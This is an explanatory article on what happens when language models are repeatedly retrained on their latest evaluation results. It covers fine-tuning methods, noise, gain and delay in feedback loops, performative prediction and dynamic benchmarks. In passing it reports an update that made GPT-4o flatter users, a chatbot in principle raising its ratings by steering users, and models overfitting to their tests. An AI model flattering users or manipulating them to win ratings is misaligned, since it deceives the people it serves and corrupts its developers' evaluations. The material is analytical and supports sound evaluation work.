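# What happens when a model is repeatedly retrained on its latest evaluation results

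## The loop of evaluating and retraining

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the network to predict very large amounts of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on much less material so that it answers questions, follows instructions and turns down certain requests. One pass of fine-tuning rarely gives the behaviour they want, so they evaluate the model, fine-tune it to correct what it does too often or not often enough, and evaluate it again.

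Repeatedly evaluating and retraining a model creates a feedback loop. Each correction is based on an evaluation of the model produced by the previous one, and any error in that evaluation carries over into the next model. Such loops, which also occur in thermostats and chemical plants, can settle on a target or swing around it. Unlike a thermostat, fine-tuning that corrects one behaviour can also change others that nobody is measuring, and it can improve results only on the test prompts.

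### One round

Each round, or pass of the loop, starts with a sample of prompts. The model answers them, and a grader (a fixed rule, a person or another model) marks each answer. The score is the share of answers with some property, such as being correct or being a refusal. It only estimates what developers care about, which is how the model behaves on all the requests people will send.

The developers then compare the score with a target. *AutoTrainess* (2026) requires AI agents that train other models to set the target and the evaluation method before any training, measure the unmodified model, and stop if it already meets the target. If the model falls short, someone has to turn the shortfall into a training signal, either examples of better answers or a reward that ranks answers. The training algorithm uses that signal to change the weights, and the developers measure the score again.

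*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) describes a similar cycle with the steps Define, Test, Diagnose and Fix. There the fix changes the prompt, the document retrieval or the choice of model, but not the weights. A developer can delete a bad instruction from a prompt, but a weight update affects the whole model, and undoing it usually means going back to an older copy.

In latest-only training, each correction uses only the scores or data from the most recent evaluation. This is the simplest way to run the loop. Developers can also pool evidence from several rounds, but doing so takes more computing and makes the loop slower to respond.

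### How a correction reaches the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. It raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer. A developer who wants fewer needless refusals would collect harmless requests that the model refused and pair each with a helpful reply.

Preference training works from comparisons. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, which is often easier than writing a good answer from scratch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a number. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, use the standard formula for this, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

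1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))),

where R is the reward model's score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model was trained only on answers from an earlier version of the language model. As training moves the language model away from that version, the reward model has to score text unlike its training data, and its scores become a poor guide. Developers therefore often penalise distance from a reference model, usually the SFT model. They measure this distance by KL divergence, which is the logarithm of an answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference, averaged over answers the new model writes. If the reference refuses a request with probability 12% and the new model refuses it with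 probability 5%, the divergence is about 0.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), counting only whether the model refuses. Differences in wording add more.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a fixed reference copy of the model.

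Such copies are checkpoints, the model's weights saved to disk at a given moment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 calls them "snapshots", and most of its evaluations concern the final one. The earlier checkpoints matter as much to anyone studying the loop, because without them no one can later test how the model behaved three rounds ago.

### Forms of the loop

The most direct form of the loop trains the model to correct the failures seen in its evaluation. *Programming with Data* (2026) describes a version in which a language model diagnoses each wrong benchmark answer and a program then generates training examples aimed at that error. The system mixes these with some of the original training data, so that the model does not forget what it had learned, and trains again from the same base checkpoint. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an agent that, for models already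 in service, checks that a weakness is systematic rather than sampling noise before it builds any training data.

*MM-DataLoop* (Peng, Ju et al., 2026) reports the scores from every round of such a loop, which few developers publish. The team ran 34 rounds on a small model that reads images and text, and scored it on five benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 57.72%. In the second round, the team added 30,000 examples with long answers, and the average was 44.70%. It recovered by the fifth round and reached 62.04% in round 17, then stayed lower for five rounds. The team attributed this to wrong labels in the training data, removed 31% of the pool, and reached 62.46% in round 23. The best average, 63.04%, came in round 33.

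In the later steps of that record, a gap of half a point between neighbouring rounds may be luck, since three recipes that each deleted the same number of examples at random scored between 62.42% and 62.93%. Peng and colleagues also compared eight rounds of score-guided choices with two sets of eight random recipes that started from the same point. The guided rounds produced the single best recipe, but feedback from the evaluation did not improve the typical correction in those rounds. They averaged 62.13%, against 62.35% and 62.24% for the random sets.

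In each round of iterated RLHF, the current language model writes pairs of answers, people (or a stand-in for them) compare the pairs, and the developers retrain the reward model on these comparisons, then train the language model against it. The developers want answers that people prefer, and usually set no target score. The new comparisons are meant to keep the reward model accurate on the language model's current answers.

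In a newer form of the loop, AI agents run the whole search, trying many training methods against a fixed set of benchmarks and keeping those that score well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each trial takes about half an hour of training. A loop that once ran a few times a year can then run more than a hundred times in two days, with methods selected on the same benchmarks every time.

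Commercial developers mix these forms. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes SFT on ideal answers, followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, and then a review. The review combines automated tests, hands-on checks by staff and a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

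### What passes from one round to the next

The most obvious way one round affects the next is through the model's weights. A developer can continue from the last round's model, restart from an early checkpoint, or start from a blend of the two. *MM-DataLoop*, *Programming with Data* and *Pioneer Agent* all restart from the base model. *Pioneer Agent* argues that any failure must then come from the current dataset, and that going back to an older dataset restores the older behaviour.

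Even if developers reset the weights each round, the dataset still holds the corrections from earlier rounds, so a bad batch from round 3 will be in the training data for round 10 unless someone removes it. Wolf and colleagues set out the options for preference data: use only the newest comparisons, keep all of them, or draw a sample of constant size from every round. Developers have a similar choice with reward models. They can use only the newest, average the scores of all the reward models so far, or average their weights into one model.

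The least visible thing that carries over between rounds is what the developers have learned and decided. Peng and colleagues keep a store of written rules, note which rounds support or contradict each rule, and draw on the rules for the next plan. Chen and colleagues start every trial in a fresh session, but the agents read a memory file, a shared forum and a leaderboard. Human teams use past lessons less formally when they decide which checkpoint to keep and which complaint to address next.

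Developers may also change the evaluation in response to a model's results. Some of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consist of difficult conversations, chosen because the company's existing models did not yet handle them well. This is a sensible way to find room for improvement, but, as OpenAI warns, it makes older models look worse than they are in ordinary use. When the test changes between rounds, successive scores measure different things, so the difference between them does not reflect the effect of training alone.

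### An example: refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the refusal of requests that sound dangerous but are not, such as how to kill a process on a computer or which household cleaners are unsafe to mix. Suppose that a developer wants the model to refuse 5% of such requests, and tests it on 400 prompts. The 5% is a compromise, because a higher rate annoys users and the developer takes a lower one as a sign that the model has also become too willing to answer requests that really are harmful. The number is only illustrative. On its own test, Anthropic measured no over-refusals for Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, and 0.34% in its consumer app. The example needs a target that the model can miss in either direction, which rules out a target of 100% correct.

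If the true rate is 5%, the test will show 20 refusals on average, but rarely exactly 20. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the true rate, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1 percentage points. About 19 tests in 20 will give a score between 3% and 7%. Two independent tests of the same unchanged model will typically differ by about 1.5 points. Real test sets run both smaller and larger than 400. To measure over-refusal, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 prompts from one benchmark and 962 from another, which at a true rate of 5% would give standard errors of 1.5 and 0.7 points.

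This arithmetic assumes a fresh random sample of prompts each time, but most developers reuse the same ones. Reuse makes the scores more consistent between rounds, but that consistency is partly misleading because any peculiarity of those 400 prompts affects the score every time. The choice of prompts can greatly affect the refusal rate. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests biology requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign ones and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, far above anything in Anthropic's general test of its later model. The reported 95% interval for Sonnet, 30.1% to 54.3%, treats 60 answers as independent, but they came from only 12 prompts asked five times each, so the uncertainty about benign biology requests in general must be wider.

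### Oscillation, drift and overfitting

Suppose the first test shows 48 refusals in 400 prompts, or 12%, and the target is 5%. The developer trains the model to refuse less, and the next test shows 2%. Training it to refuse more gives 9%, and training it to refuse less again gives 3%. If the model's true refusal rate is moving back and forth across the target like this, the loop is oscillating. When the swings are small, the sequence of scores isn't enough to establish this, because noise alone will put some scores above the target and some below. The developer can check by retesting the saved checkpoints on a much larger fresh sample, such as 4,000 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points. The model has oscillated if the checkpoints still alternate between 3% and 7%, but the earlier swings were noise if all the checkpoints score near 5%.

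Drift is an unintended change that accumulates over rounds, often in behaviour that the evaluation does not measure. The refusal rate may stay at 5% for six rounds while the model agrees with users' mistaken beliefs a little more each time. To detect this, the developer needs to run other tests on every checkpoint and compare the results with those of the first checkpoint. Comparing only with the previous round can miss a change that is small at each step. A single update can also change behaviour that the evaluation does not measure. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The automated tests and the user trial had looked good, but none of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy, and the company overrode some expert testers who felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew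 the update within days and began adding a test for sycophancy.

A model has overfitted to the evaluation when its score improves on the test used in the loop but not on fresh tests of the same property. The developer can check for this by comparing one checkpoint's scores on the two kinds of test. If the model refuses 5% of the usual 400 prompts and 9% of 400 new ones drawn in the same way, the gap is a little over twice its standard error of 1.8 points, and the training has probably fixed the model's responses to those prompts more than its general behaviour. A stricter check uses a held-out evaluation, whose results never influence training or the choice of a model. For its tests of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help), OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker that had produced none of the training data. This kept the attacker out of training,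 but the test results may still have influenced later decisions.

In *MM-DataLoop*, the same five benchmarks guided every round of retraining and supplied the final scores. Nearly 70% of the total gain came from one of them, MMBench, where accuracy rose from 55.11% to 73.54%, while two others ended slightly below their starting points. By round 29, average scores had risen by 3.68 points on questions with listed options and fallen by 2.14 points on questions with free-form or numeric answers. The model may have become better at understanding images, or it may mostly have learned to pick an option in the expected format. Testing it on new questions that require the same skills but use a different format would show which.

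## How step size, noise and delay make scores swing

In the refusal example, the developer's corrections took the score from 12% to 2%, then to 9% and 3%. A simple equation shows how such swings arise. Let e(t) be the true error in round t, which is the model's true refusal rate minus the 5% target, in percentage points. The test measures this error with some random noise, and training removes a fraction g of whatever the test showed:

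e(t+1) = e(t) − g(e(t) + noise).

The fraction g is the gain. The equation reduces a whole round of training to one number, so its exact limits are only a rough guide to real models.

### Corrections that are too large

Without noise, the equation becomes e(t+1) = (1 − g)e(t), so after t rounds the error is (1 − g)^t times its starting value.

When the gain is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks and stays on the same side of the target. With a gain of 0.5, a model that starts at 12% goes to 8.5%, 6.75% and 5.9%. A gain of exactly 1 reaches the target in one round. When the gain is between 1 and 2, the multiplier is between -1 and 0, so the model crosses the target every round and lands closer each time. With a gain of 1.5, it goes from 12% to 1.5%, 6.75%, 4.1% and 5.4%.

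At a gain of 2, the model's refusal rate alternates between two values forever, and above 2 the swings grow. Suppose the gain is 2.2 and the rate starts two percentage points too high, at 7%. It then goes to 2.6%, 7.9%, 1.5%, 9.1%, almost 0% and 11%. The next value would be below zero, which is impossible, so the equation stops applying there.

The developer's scores of 12%, 2%, 9% and 3% are close to what a gain of 1.5 would produce. That gain predicts 1.5% after the 12%, 6.5% after the 2%, and 3% after the 9%. The actual 9% is 2.5 points above the predicted 6.5%, a difference that is large for noise on a test of 400 prompts but possible.

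### What noise adds

Even with a small gain the model never quite comes to rest, because each test contains new noise and the developer corrects for that too. Call the variance of the noise σ² and the variance of the true error V. If the noise in each round is independent of what came before, one round turns V into

(1 − g)²V + g²σ².

The first part is what remains of the old error, and the second is the noise that training has just put into the model. In the long run the two balance and V stops changing. Setting the expression equal to V and solving gives

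V = gσ²/(2 − g).

The score contains the true error plus the noise of the latest test, so its variance is V + σ², or 2σ²/(2 − g). Both formulas hold for gains between 0 and 2, and both variances grow without limit as the gain approaches 2.

On the 400-prompt test, σ is about 1.09 points at a true rate of 5%. For several gains, the table lists the lasting error, as a standard deviation in percentage points, and the number of rounds a noiseless loop would need to reduce the starting error from 7 points to below half a point.

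| Gain | Rounds needed | Lasting spread of the true rate | Lasting spread of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1.89 | 2.18 |
| 1.8 | 12 | 3.27 | 3.45 |

Gains of 0.5 and 1.5 correct the model equally fast, but 1.5 leaves three times as much error in it, so there is no reason to aim for a gain above 1. At a gain of exactly 1, training copies all of the test's noise into the model. At low gains, much of this effect is hard to see in the scores. Raising the gain from 0.1 to 0.5 more than doubles the spread of the true rate but barely changes the spread of the scores.

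A larger test narrows the spreads at any gain, and ten times as many prompts would divide them all by about 3.2. But if the developer reuses the same 400 prompts every round, and the model happens to refuse them one percentage point more often than harmless requests in general, the loop will settle at a score of 5% and a true refusal rate of 4%, whatever the gain.

Chip factories adjust their machines in much the same way, which engineers call run-to-run control. A machine processes a batch of silicon wafers, the factory measures them, and a formula changes the machine's settings for the next batch. In *Run-to-Run Control of Static Systems*, Kosut, de Roover and colleagues derive the same two variances and work through a process that starts two standard deviations (2σ) off target. A gain of 1 removes the bias immediately and leaves a typical error of 1.4σ. A gain of 0.1 lowers the error to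 1.05σ but needs about 30 runs, so they prefer 0.5, which gives 1.15σ after a few runs. For a developer who retrains once a month, 30 rounds would take two and a half years.

In the factory, the noise is in the wafers themselves, so customers receive products with the larger variance, 2σ²/(2 − g). The noise in a refusal score comes from the choice of test prompts, so users experience only the variance in the model's true rate, which is gσ²/(2 − g).

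### Deming's funnel

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel and some marbles to teach managers when not to adjust a process. Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, describes the demonstration, which Deming credited to Lloyd Nelson. Someone aims the funnel at a target, drops marbles through it one at a time, and marks where each lands. The marbles scatter at random. After each drop, the person follows one of four rules:

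1. Leave the funnel where it is.
2. Move the funnel from its current position by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction.
3. Place the funnel on the other side of the target, as far away as the last marble landed.
4. Place the funnel directly over the spot where the last marble landed.

Leaving the funnel alone gives the best results. If the person moves it back by the last miss, the next marble's error is its own scatter minus the previous marble's scatter, which doubles the variance. *The Funnel Experiment* (Singer and Ben-Gal, 2007) reports this doubling from an earlier analysis. This adjustment is the loop with a gain of 1, for which the formula also gives 2σ². If the person instead places the funnel across the target from where the last marble landed, the marbles land on alternating sides of the target, further and further out.

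Placing the funnel over the last landing spot produces a random walk. Each marble's scatter adds to that of all earlier marbles, so after t drops the typical distance from the target is σ√t.

The Deming Institute calls it "tampering" when people make changes without studying why results vary, such as rewriting a company's policy after the latest employee survey. In his MIT lecture *Cycle to Cycle Control*, Hardt describes a large processing plant whose operators constantly adjusted the settings. A Harvard Business School professor suspected that this did no good and, with the managers' agreement, had the controls secretly disconnected. The plant's output became less variable. Hardt told the story from memory and called this sort of evidence circumstantial, but the result is what the formula predicts for a process that was already stable.

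*A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* (Macgregor, 1990) argues that the funnel's lesson rarely applies in industries with continuous processes, where active control has worked very well for decades. Conditions there change, and a process that nobody adjusts will drift. *On the interaction between measurement strategy and control performance in semiconductor manufacturing* (Su, Yu and Ogunnaike, 2008) calculates the best gain for a process that has both passing noise and lasting shifts. The best gain is 0 if all the variation is passing noise, 1 if it is all lasting shifts, and somewhere in between for a mixture.

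A saved checkpoint does not change by itself. If its true refusal rate is already 5%, leaving it alone keeps the error at zero, and correcting it after a noisy score can only make it worse. The demonstration starts with the funnel over the target, but the example model starts at 12%, so the developer's first correction is not tampering. Further corrections become hard to justify once the scores stay between about 3% and 7%, the range that noise alone would produce. They may still be justified if the developer is also training the model for other purposes, since that training may shift the true refusal rate.

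### Aiming at the target or at the last result

Moving the funnel back by the last miss and placing it over the last marble both give full weight to a single noisy result. The first rule keeps the original target, so a bad correction shows up in the next result and the following correction removes it. Placing the funnel over the last marble makes that result the new aim, and no later step brings the funnel back. Pyzdek's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* gives the example of an expert who trains a group of people, who train others, who train others again. Each group copies the one before it, including its mistakes.

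When a model is retrained each round to state its latest measured accuracy, its reports stay scattered around its true accuracy. Suppose a developer tests the model on 400 new questions each round and its true accuracy is 80%. The standard error is 2 points, so the model might report 81% in one round, then 78%, then 83%. Each report copies the last result, but the reports don't follow a random walk, because the model still answers 80% of questions correctly and every test measures that accuracy afresh. The reports are typically 2 points off, however many rounds the developer runs.

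The score follows a random walk only if the model's behaviour changes to match the accuracy it reports. Suppose the model may decline questions, and training it to report 83% also makes it decline difficult ones until it gets 83% of the rest right. The next test then measures a model whose accuracy really is 83%, so the noise from that test adds to the noise from earlier ones. With 2 points of noise per round, the accuracy after 25 rounds would typically be about 10 points from where it began (2 × √25).

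If the behaviour follows the report only part of the way, the errors stop accumulating. Say that accuracy moves a fraction λ of the distance from its original 80% to the reported figure. Its variance then levels off at

λ²σ²/(1 − λ²).

The typical error is about 1.2 points when λ is 0.5 and about 4.1 points when λ is 0.9. It grows without limit only when λ reaches 1. A model's accuracy seems unlikely to follow a stated number that completely, so unreliable reports are the more realistic worry.

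### Misjudging the effect of a correction

Developers don't set the gain directly. They choose how many examples to add and how long to train, and the gain depends on how strongly the model responds. Chip engineers have the same problem, and they start from an estimate of how much the product changes when they change the recipe. Wang and He, in *EWMA Run-to-Run Controllers with Gain Updating*, give the stability condition for the most common kind of run-to-run controller:

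0 < (true effect ÷ estimated effect) × weight < 2.

The weight is how much the controller relies on the newest measurement rather than older ones. In an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), older results count for less and less. When measurements arrive on time, the product equals the gain g, so this is the same limit of 2 as before.

Suppose a developer believes that every 1,000 extra examples of helpful replies lower the refusal rate by 1 point. The rate is 7 points too high, so the developer adds 7,000 examples. If 1,000 examples actually lower the rate by 1.5 points, the gain is 1.5, and the rate overshoots the target but eventually settles. If they lower it by 2.5 points, the gain is 2.5 and the swings grow. Acting on only half of the measured error would halve that gain to 1.25, which is stable. Overestimating the effect does less harm because it only slows the loop.

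The response may also change over time. Wang and He show that if the true effect keeps growing while the controller uses a fixed estimate, the loop eventually becomes unstable at any weight, so the controller has to update its estimate. If something instead pushes the output itself by a constant amount every run, a stable loop settles off target by the size of the push divided by the gain. For example, if other training adds half a point of refusals each round, a gain of 0.5 leaves the model 1 point too high, and a gain of 0.1 leaves it 5 points too high. A very small gain therefore limits the effect of noise but allows a large error under a steady push.

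### Scores that arrive late

Suppose that people grade the answers, and that this takes so long that the developer has to plan each round with the score from the round before. Without noise, the equation becomes

e(t+1) = e(t) − g·e(t−1).

With a gain of 0.5 and scores that arrive on time, the model's refusal rate never crosses the 5% target. When scores arrive one round late, the rate goes from 12% to 8.5%, 5%, 3.25%, 3.25%, 4.1% and 5%. The model reached the target after the second round, but the developer had only the first round's score of 8.5% and so trained it to refuse even less.

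To find where the overshooting begins, look for solutions in which every round multiplies the error by the same number z. Putting this into the equation gives z² − z + g = 0, so

z = (1 ± √(1 − 4g))/2.

Up to a gain of 1/4, both values of z are positive numbers below 1, and the error fades without changing sign. Above 1/4, the formula takes the square root of a negative number, so both values of z are complex and the error swings between positive and negative. The size of these complex values is √g, so the swings die out if the gain is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. At a gain of exactly 1, a model that starts at 9% goes to 5%, 1%, 1%, 5% and 9%, then keeps repeating those six values.

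A gain slightly above 1/4 does little harm. At a gain of 0.3, the example model goes less than a tenth of a point below its target before turning back. The limit of 1 is more serious, because a gain of 1 would have been ideal for reaching the target quickly if the scores had arrived without delay.

Longer delays lower both limits. For a loop whose scores are k rounds late, *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) gives k^k/(k+1)^(k+1) as the highest gain at which the error can fade without crossing zero. That is 1/4 for one round and about 0.15 for two. Su and colleagues derive the gain at which the loop becomes unstable, which is 2 sin(π/(4k + 2)) in the same notation. That is 2 with no extra delay, 1 with one round and about 0.62 with two.

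One remedy is to correct less often. Su and colleagues show that the effect of a delay depends on its length in measured runs. If a factory measures every third wafer and the results take up to three wafers to come back, each result is ready in time for the next measured wafer. A developer whose graders need two rounds could similarly correct every second round, which is slower but removes the extra delay. Faster measurement shortens the delay without making corrections less frequent. In one of their factory examples, cutting the delay from eight runs to four reduces the variance by 39%.

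The other remedy is to track corrections whose results have not yet come in. When the score of 12% arrives, the developer has already trained the model once and expects that to have removed 3.5 of the 7 points of error. The developer therefore corrects half of the remaining 3.5 or so points instead of half of 7. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (Ai, Wong and Jang, 2015) analyzes a controller that does this by matching each late measurement to the recipe that produced it. With a fixed delay, the controller is stable at any weight between 0 and 1 as long as the estimated effect of a change is more than half the true effect. If the estimate is lower than that, the weight must be reduced, and the range of safe weights shrinks as the delay grows.

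*On the stability of MIMO EWMA run-to-run controllers with metrology delay* (Good and Qin, 2006) derives a similar condition for machines with several settings and several measured results, and it covers any length of delay. In both cases the controller needs a reasonable prediction of what each correction does, which a developer who has run only a few rounds of fine-tuning may not have.

### Where neural networks differ

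Fine-tuning changes a model's refusal rate by different amounts at different starting rates, even when it applies the same push to the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing). If every prompt has the same chance of a refusal, a push that takes the rate from 12% to 5% would take it from 40% to about 20%, and from 5% to about 2%. The gain therefore depends on the current refusal rate. It may also depend on the direction of the change, since 1,000 examples of refusals may not raise the rate by as much as 1,000 helpful replies lower it.

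The linear equation is still useful close to the target, where almost any smooth response is roughly a straight line. Kosut and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated furnace with a nonlinear response, and it still settled in about 2 runs with a gain of 1 and about 30 with a gain of 0.1. The limit of 2 applies only to a constant gain. A round with a gain of 2.5 overshoots the target and makes the error 1.5 times as large, but a following round with a gain of 0.5 halves it, so the error ends up smaller than it started.

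A bigger difference is that a network's state consists of many weights. A factory can return a temperature to its old setting, but training a model to refuse less and then to refuse more doesn't restore its old weights. Two checkpoints that both refuse 5% of harmless requests may refuse different ones, and may respond differently to the next batch of examples. Restarting from the same base model every round avoids part of this problem.

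The equation also leaves out any effect of the model's behavior on the requests it receives. There is no such effect with a fixed list of test prompts, but users may change what they ask once they learn what the model refuses.

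## When the model changes the data it is judged on

The loop described so far has a fixed target and a fixed list of prompts. Many developers also judge a model on data that it has influenced, so retraining changes both the model and the data used to judge it next. Users rate the answers they get, and their preferences depend partly on what they got used to in earlier versions. Testers look for failures in the current version, so each new version changes which failures they can find.

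### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it is about. A bank that expects an applicant to default will charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) worked out in *Performative Prediction* what happens when someone keeps retraining a model whose predictions have this effect. They describe the effect with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data once people use a model with weights θ.

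Their version of retraining is called repeated risk minimisation. Each round, the developer collects data produced under the current model and finds the weights that fit those data best:

θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss ℓ(z; θ) on data z from D(θ(t)).

The loss ℓ measures how badly a model does on one data point z. Each new model fits the newest data as well as any model can, which is an extreme form of latest-only training.

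Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot to give answers of the length that users rate highest. Users judge length partly by what they are used to, so when answers average h words, they prefer 100 + 0.5h words. If the model starts at 400 words, successive rounds of retraining take it to 300, 250, 225 and then about 212. It approaches 200 words, which is a stable point because users there prefer the length they already get, so retraining would change nothing. Each round corrects the whole error (a gain of 1), which would reach a fixed target in one round, but here the target moves by half as much as the model does.

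The influence can also be negative, if longer answers make users want shorter ones. Suppose users prefer 440 − 1.2h words when the current answers are h words long. The stable point is still 200, but a model that starts at 250 words goes to 140, 272 and then 114, moving further from 200 each time. Smaller corrections would fix this. With a gain of 0.5, each round reduces the error to a tenth of its size and reverses its direction. If the influence were +1.2, each increase in length would make users want a still larger one, and smaller corrections would only slow the model's movement away from the stable point.

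### Stable and optimal models

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is the loss each model would have on its own data after deployment. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one version of their example, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. (A second coin, equally biased towards tails, mirrors the first.)

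The stable value of θ is 0.25, at which the model predicts a 75% chance of heads and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. At the optimal value, 1/3, the model predicts 83% and the coin lands heads 77% of the time, but the average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. The exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

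In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner call this second way of lowering the loss "steering", as opposed to learning. A chatbot could in principle raise its ratings by steering, by making users easier to please. Retraining on the latest data is not meant to produce such effects, but it does not rule them out. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give the developer a reason to change it, even if a different model would do better once people used it.

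### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

εβ/γ < 1.

The three quantities have these meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the weights of two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other.
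- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much a change in the data can change the gradient, which is the push that training gives to the weights.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. It measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and so how firmly the data hold the best weights in place.

The proof compares two models whose weights differ by d. Their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients differ by at most εβd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the best weights for the two datasets differ by at most εβd/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, a round of retraining brings the two models closer together. If one of them is the stable point, retraining doesn't change it, so the other must move towards it.

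Each round, the distance to the stable point is multiplied by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least about a thousandfold. In the answer-length example with squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio equals the strength of the users' reaction, which is 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

Retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions does not hold. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the loss is a straight line, so it has no curvature and the best weight is always at one end of the allowed range. Retraining then jumps between 1 and −1, however weak the model's influence on the data is.

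### Retraining that alternates for ever

The simplest failure involves a model that predicts one number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The loss is the squared difference between θ and the outcome.

Suppose the first model predicts 1. The outcome is then 0, so the developer retrains the model to predict 0. That makes the outcome 1, so the next model predicts 1, and the predictions alternate forever. Each retrained model has a loss of 0 on its training data and then a loss of 1, the worst possible, on the data that follow. A developer who checked only the fit to the latest data would see a perfect result every round.

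A constant prediction of 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 after deployment, the lowest that any single prediction can achieve. But it is not stable, because its outcome is 0 and retraining would move the prediction to 0. No other prediction is stable either, because the outcome jumps at 1/2 from above the prediction to below it and never equals it. If the outcome responded continuously to the prediction, a stable point would have to exist, since a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must cross the diagonal, where prediction and outcome are equal.

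Such jumps arise whenever someone acts on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold get extra help and become much more likely to graduate. A chatbot developer could create a similar jump by acting on whichever complaint is most common. Suppose most users complain about too many warnings when more than half of the answers carry one, and about too few otherwise. Training only on the latest results could then make the chatbot swing between always warning and never warning.

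Farina and Perdomo also show that the alternation dies out if the developer retrains on all the outcomes so far. Each new outcome then counts for less, and the predictions settle close to 1/2.

### When the influence is strong

In the answer-length example with a reaction of −1.2, retraining never reaches the stable point, but anyone who knows the formula can find it with a line of algebra. Finding a stable point is harder in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that the problem is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in a general game, for which they consider an efficient method unlikely. The result holds even for a squared loss and data that shift linearly with the weights.

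They also prove a limit that does not depend on any assumption about which problems are hard. A method that can only try a model and see what retraining on the resulting data would give may need a number of tries that grows exponentially with the number of weights.

These are worst-case results, so they do not show that typical problems are hard. The problem also remains tractable when the ratio is slightly above 1, though how far above depends on the precision needed. A stronger penalty on the weights could push the ratio below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it might remove the stable points worth finding. However, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Moritz Hardt, 2026) proves that a suitable penalty can make retraining converge under strong influence. Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness by choosing at random among several models.

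### Benchmarks made of the model's failures

A dynamic benchmark is a set of examples that grows in rounds. In each round, annotators find and add questions that the current model gets wrong, and developers retrain the model on the enlarged set. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses how much this process can achieve in the long run.

The researchers assume that a model trained on any mixture of examples gets at most a small fraction, a, of that mixture wrong. They also assume that annotators find all the current model's failures and that some perfect classifier exists. The first model trains on ordinary data, the second on equal parts of ordinary data and the first model's failures, and the third on equal parts of ordinary data, the first model's failures and the second model's failures. The final answer is the majority vote of the three models.

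If training were perfect (a = 0), no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake. At most one of the three could be wrong on any example, so the vote would always be right.

With imperfect training, the second model may put all its errors into one half of its mixture. It can therefore be wrong on up to 2a of the ordinary examples, or repeat up to 2a of the first model's mistakes. For the third model, whose mixture has three parts, both limits are 3a. The vote fails only where at least two models are wrong:

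| Models that are both wrong | Largest possible share of examples | With a = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | a × 2a = 2a² | 0.5% |
| First and third | a × 3a = 3a² | 0.75% |
| Second and third | 2a × 3a = 6a² | 1.5% |

The total is 11a², or 2.75%, compared with 5% for the first model alone. At a = 1% the relative improvement is much larger, from 1% to 0.11%.

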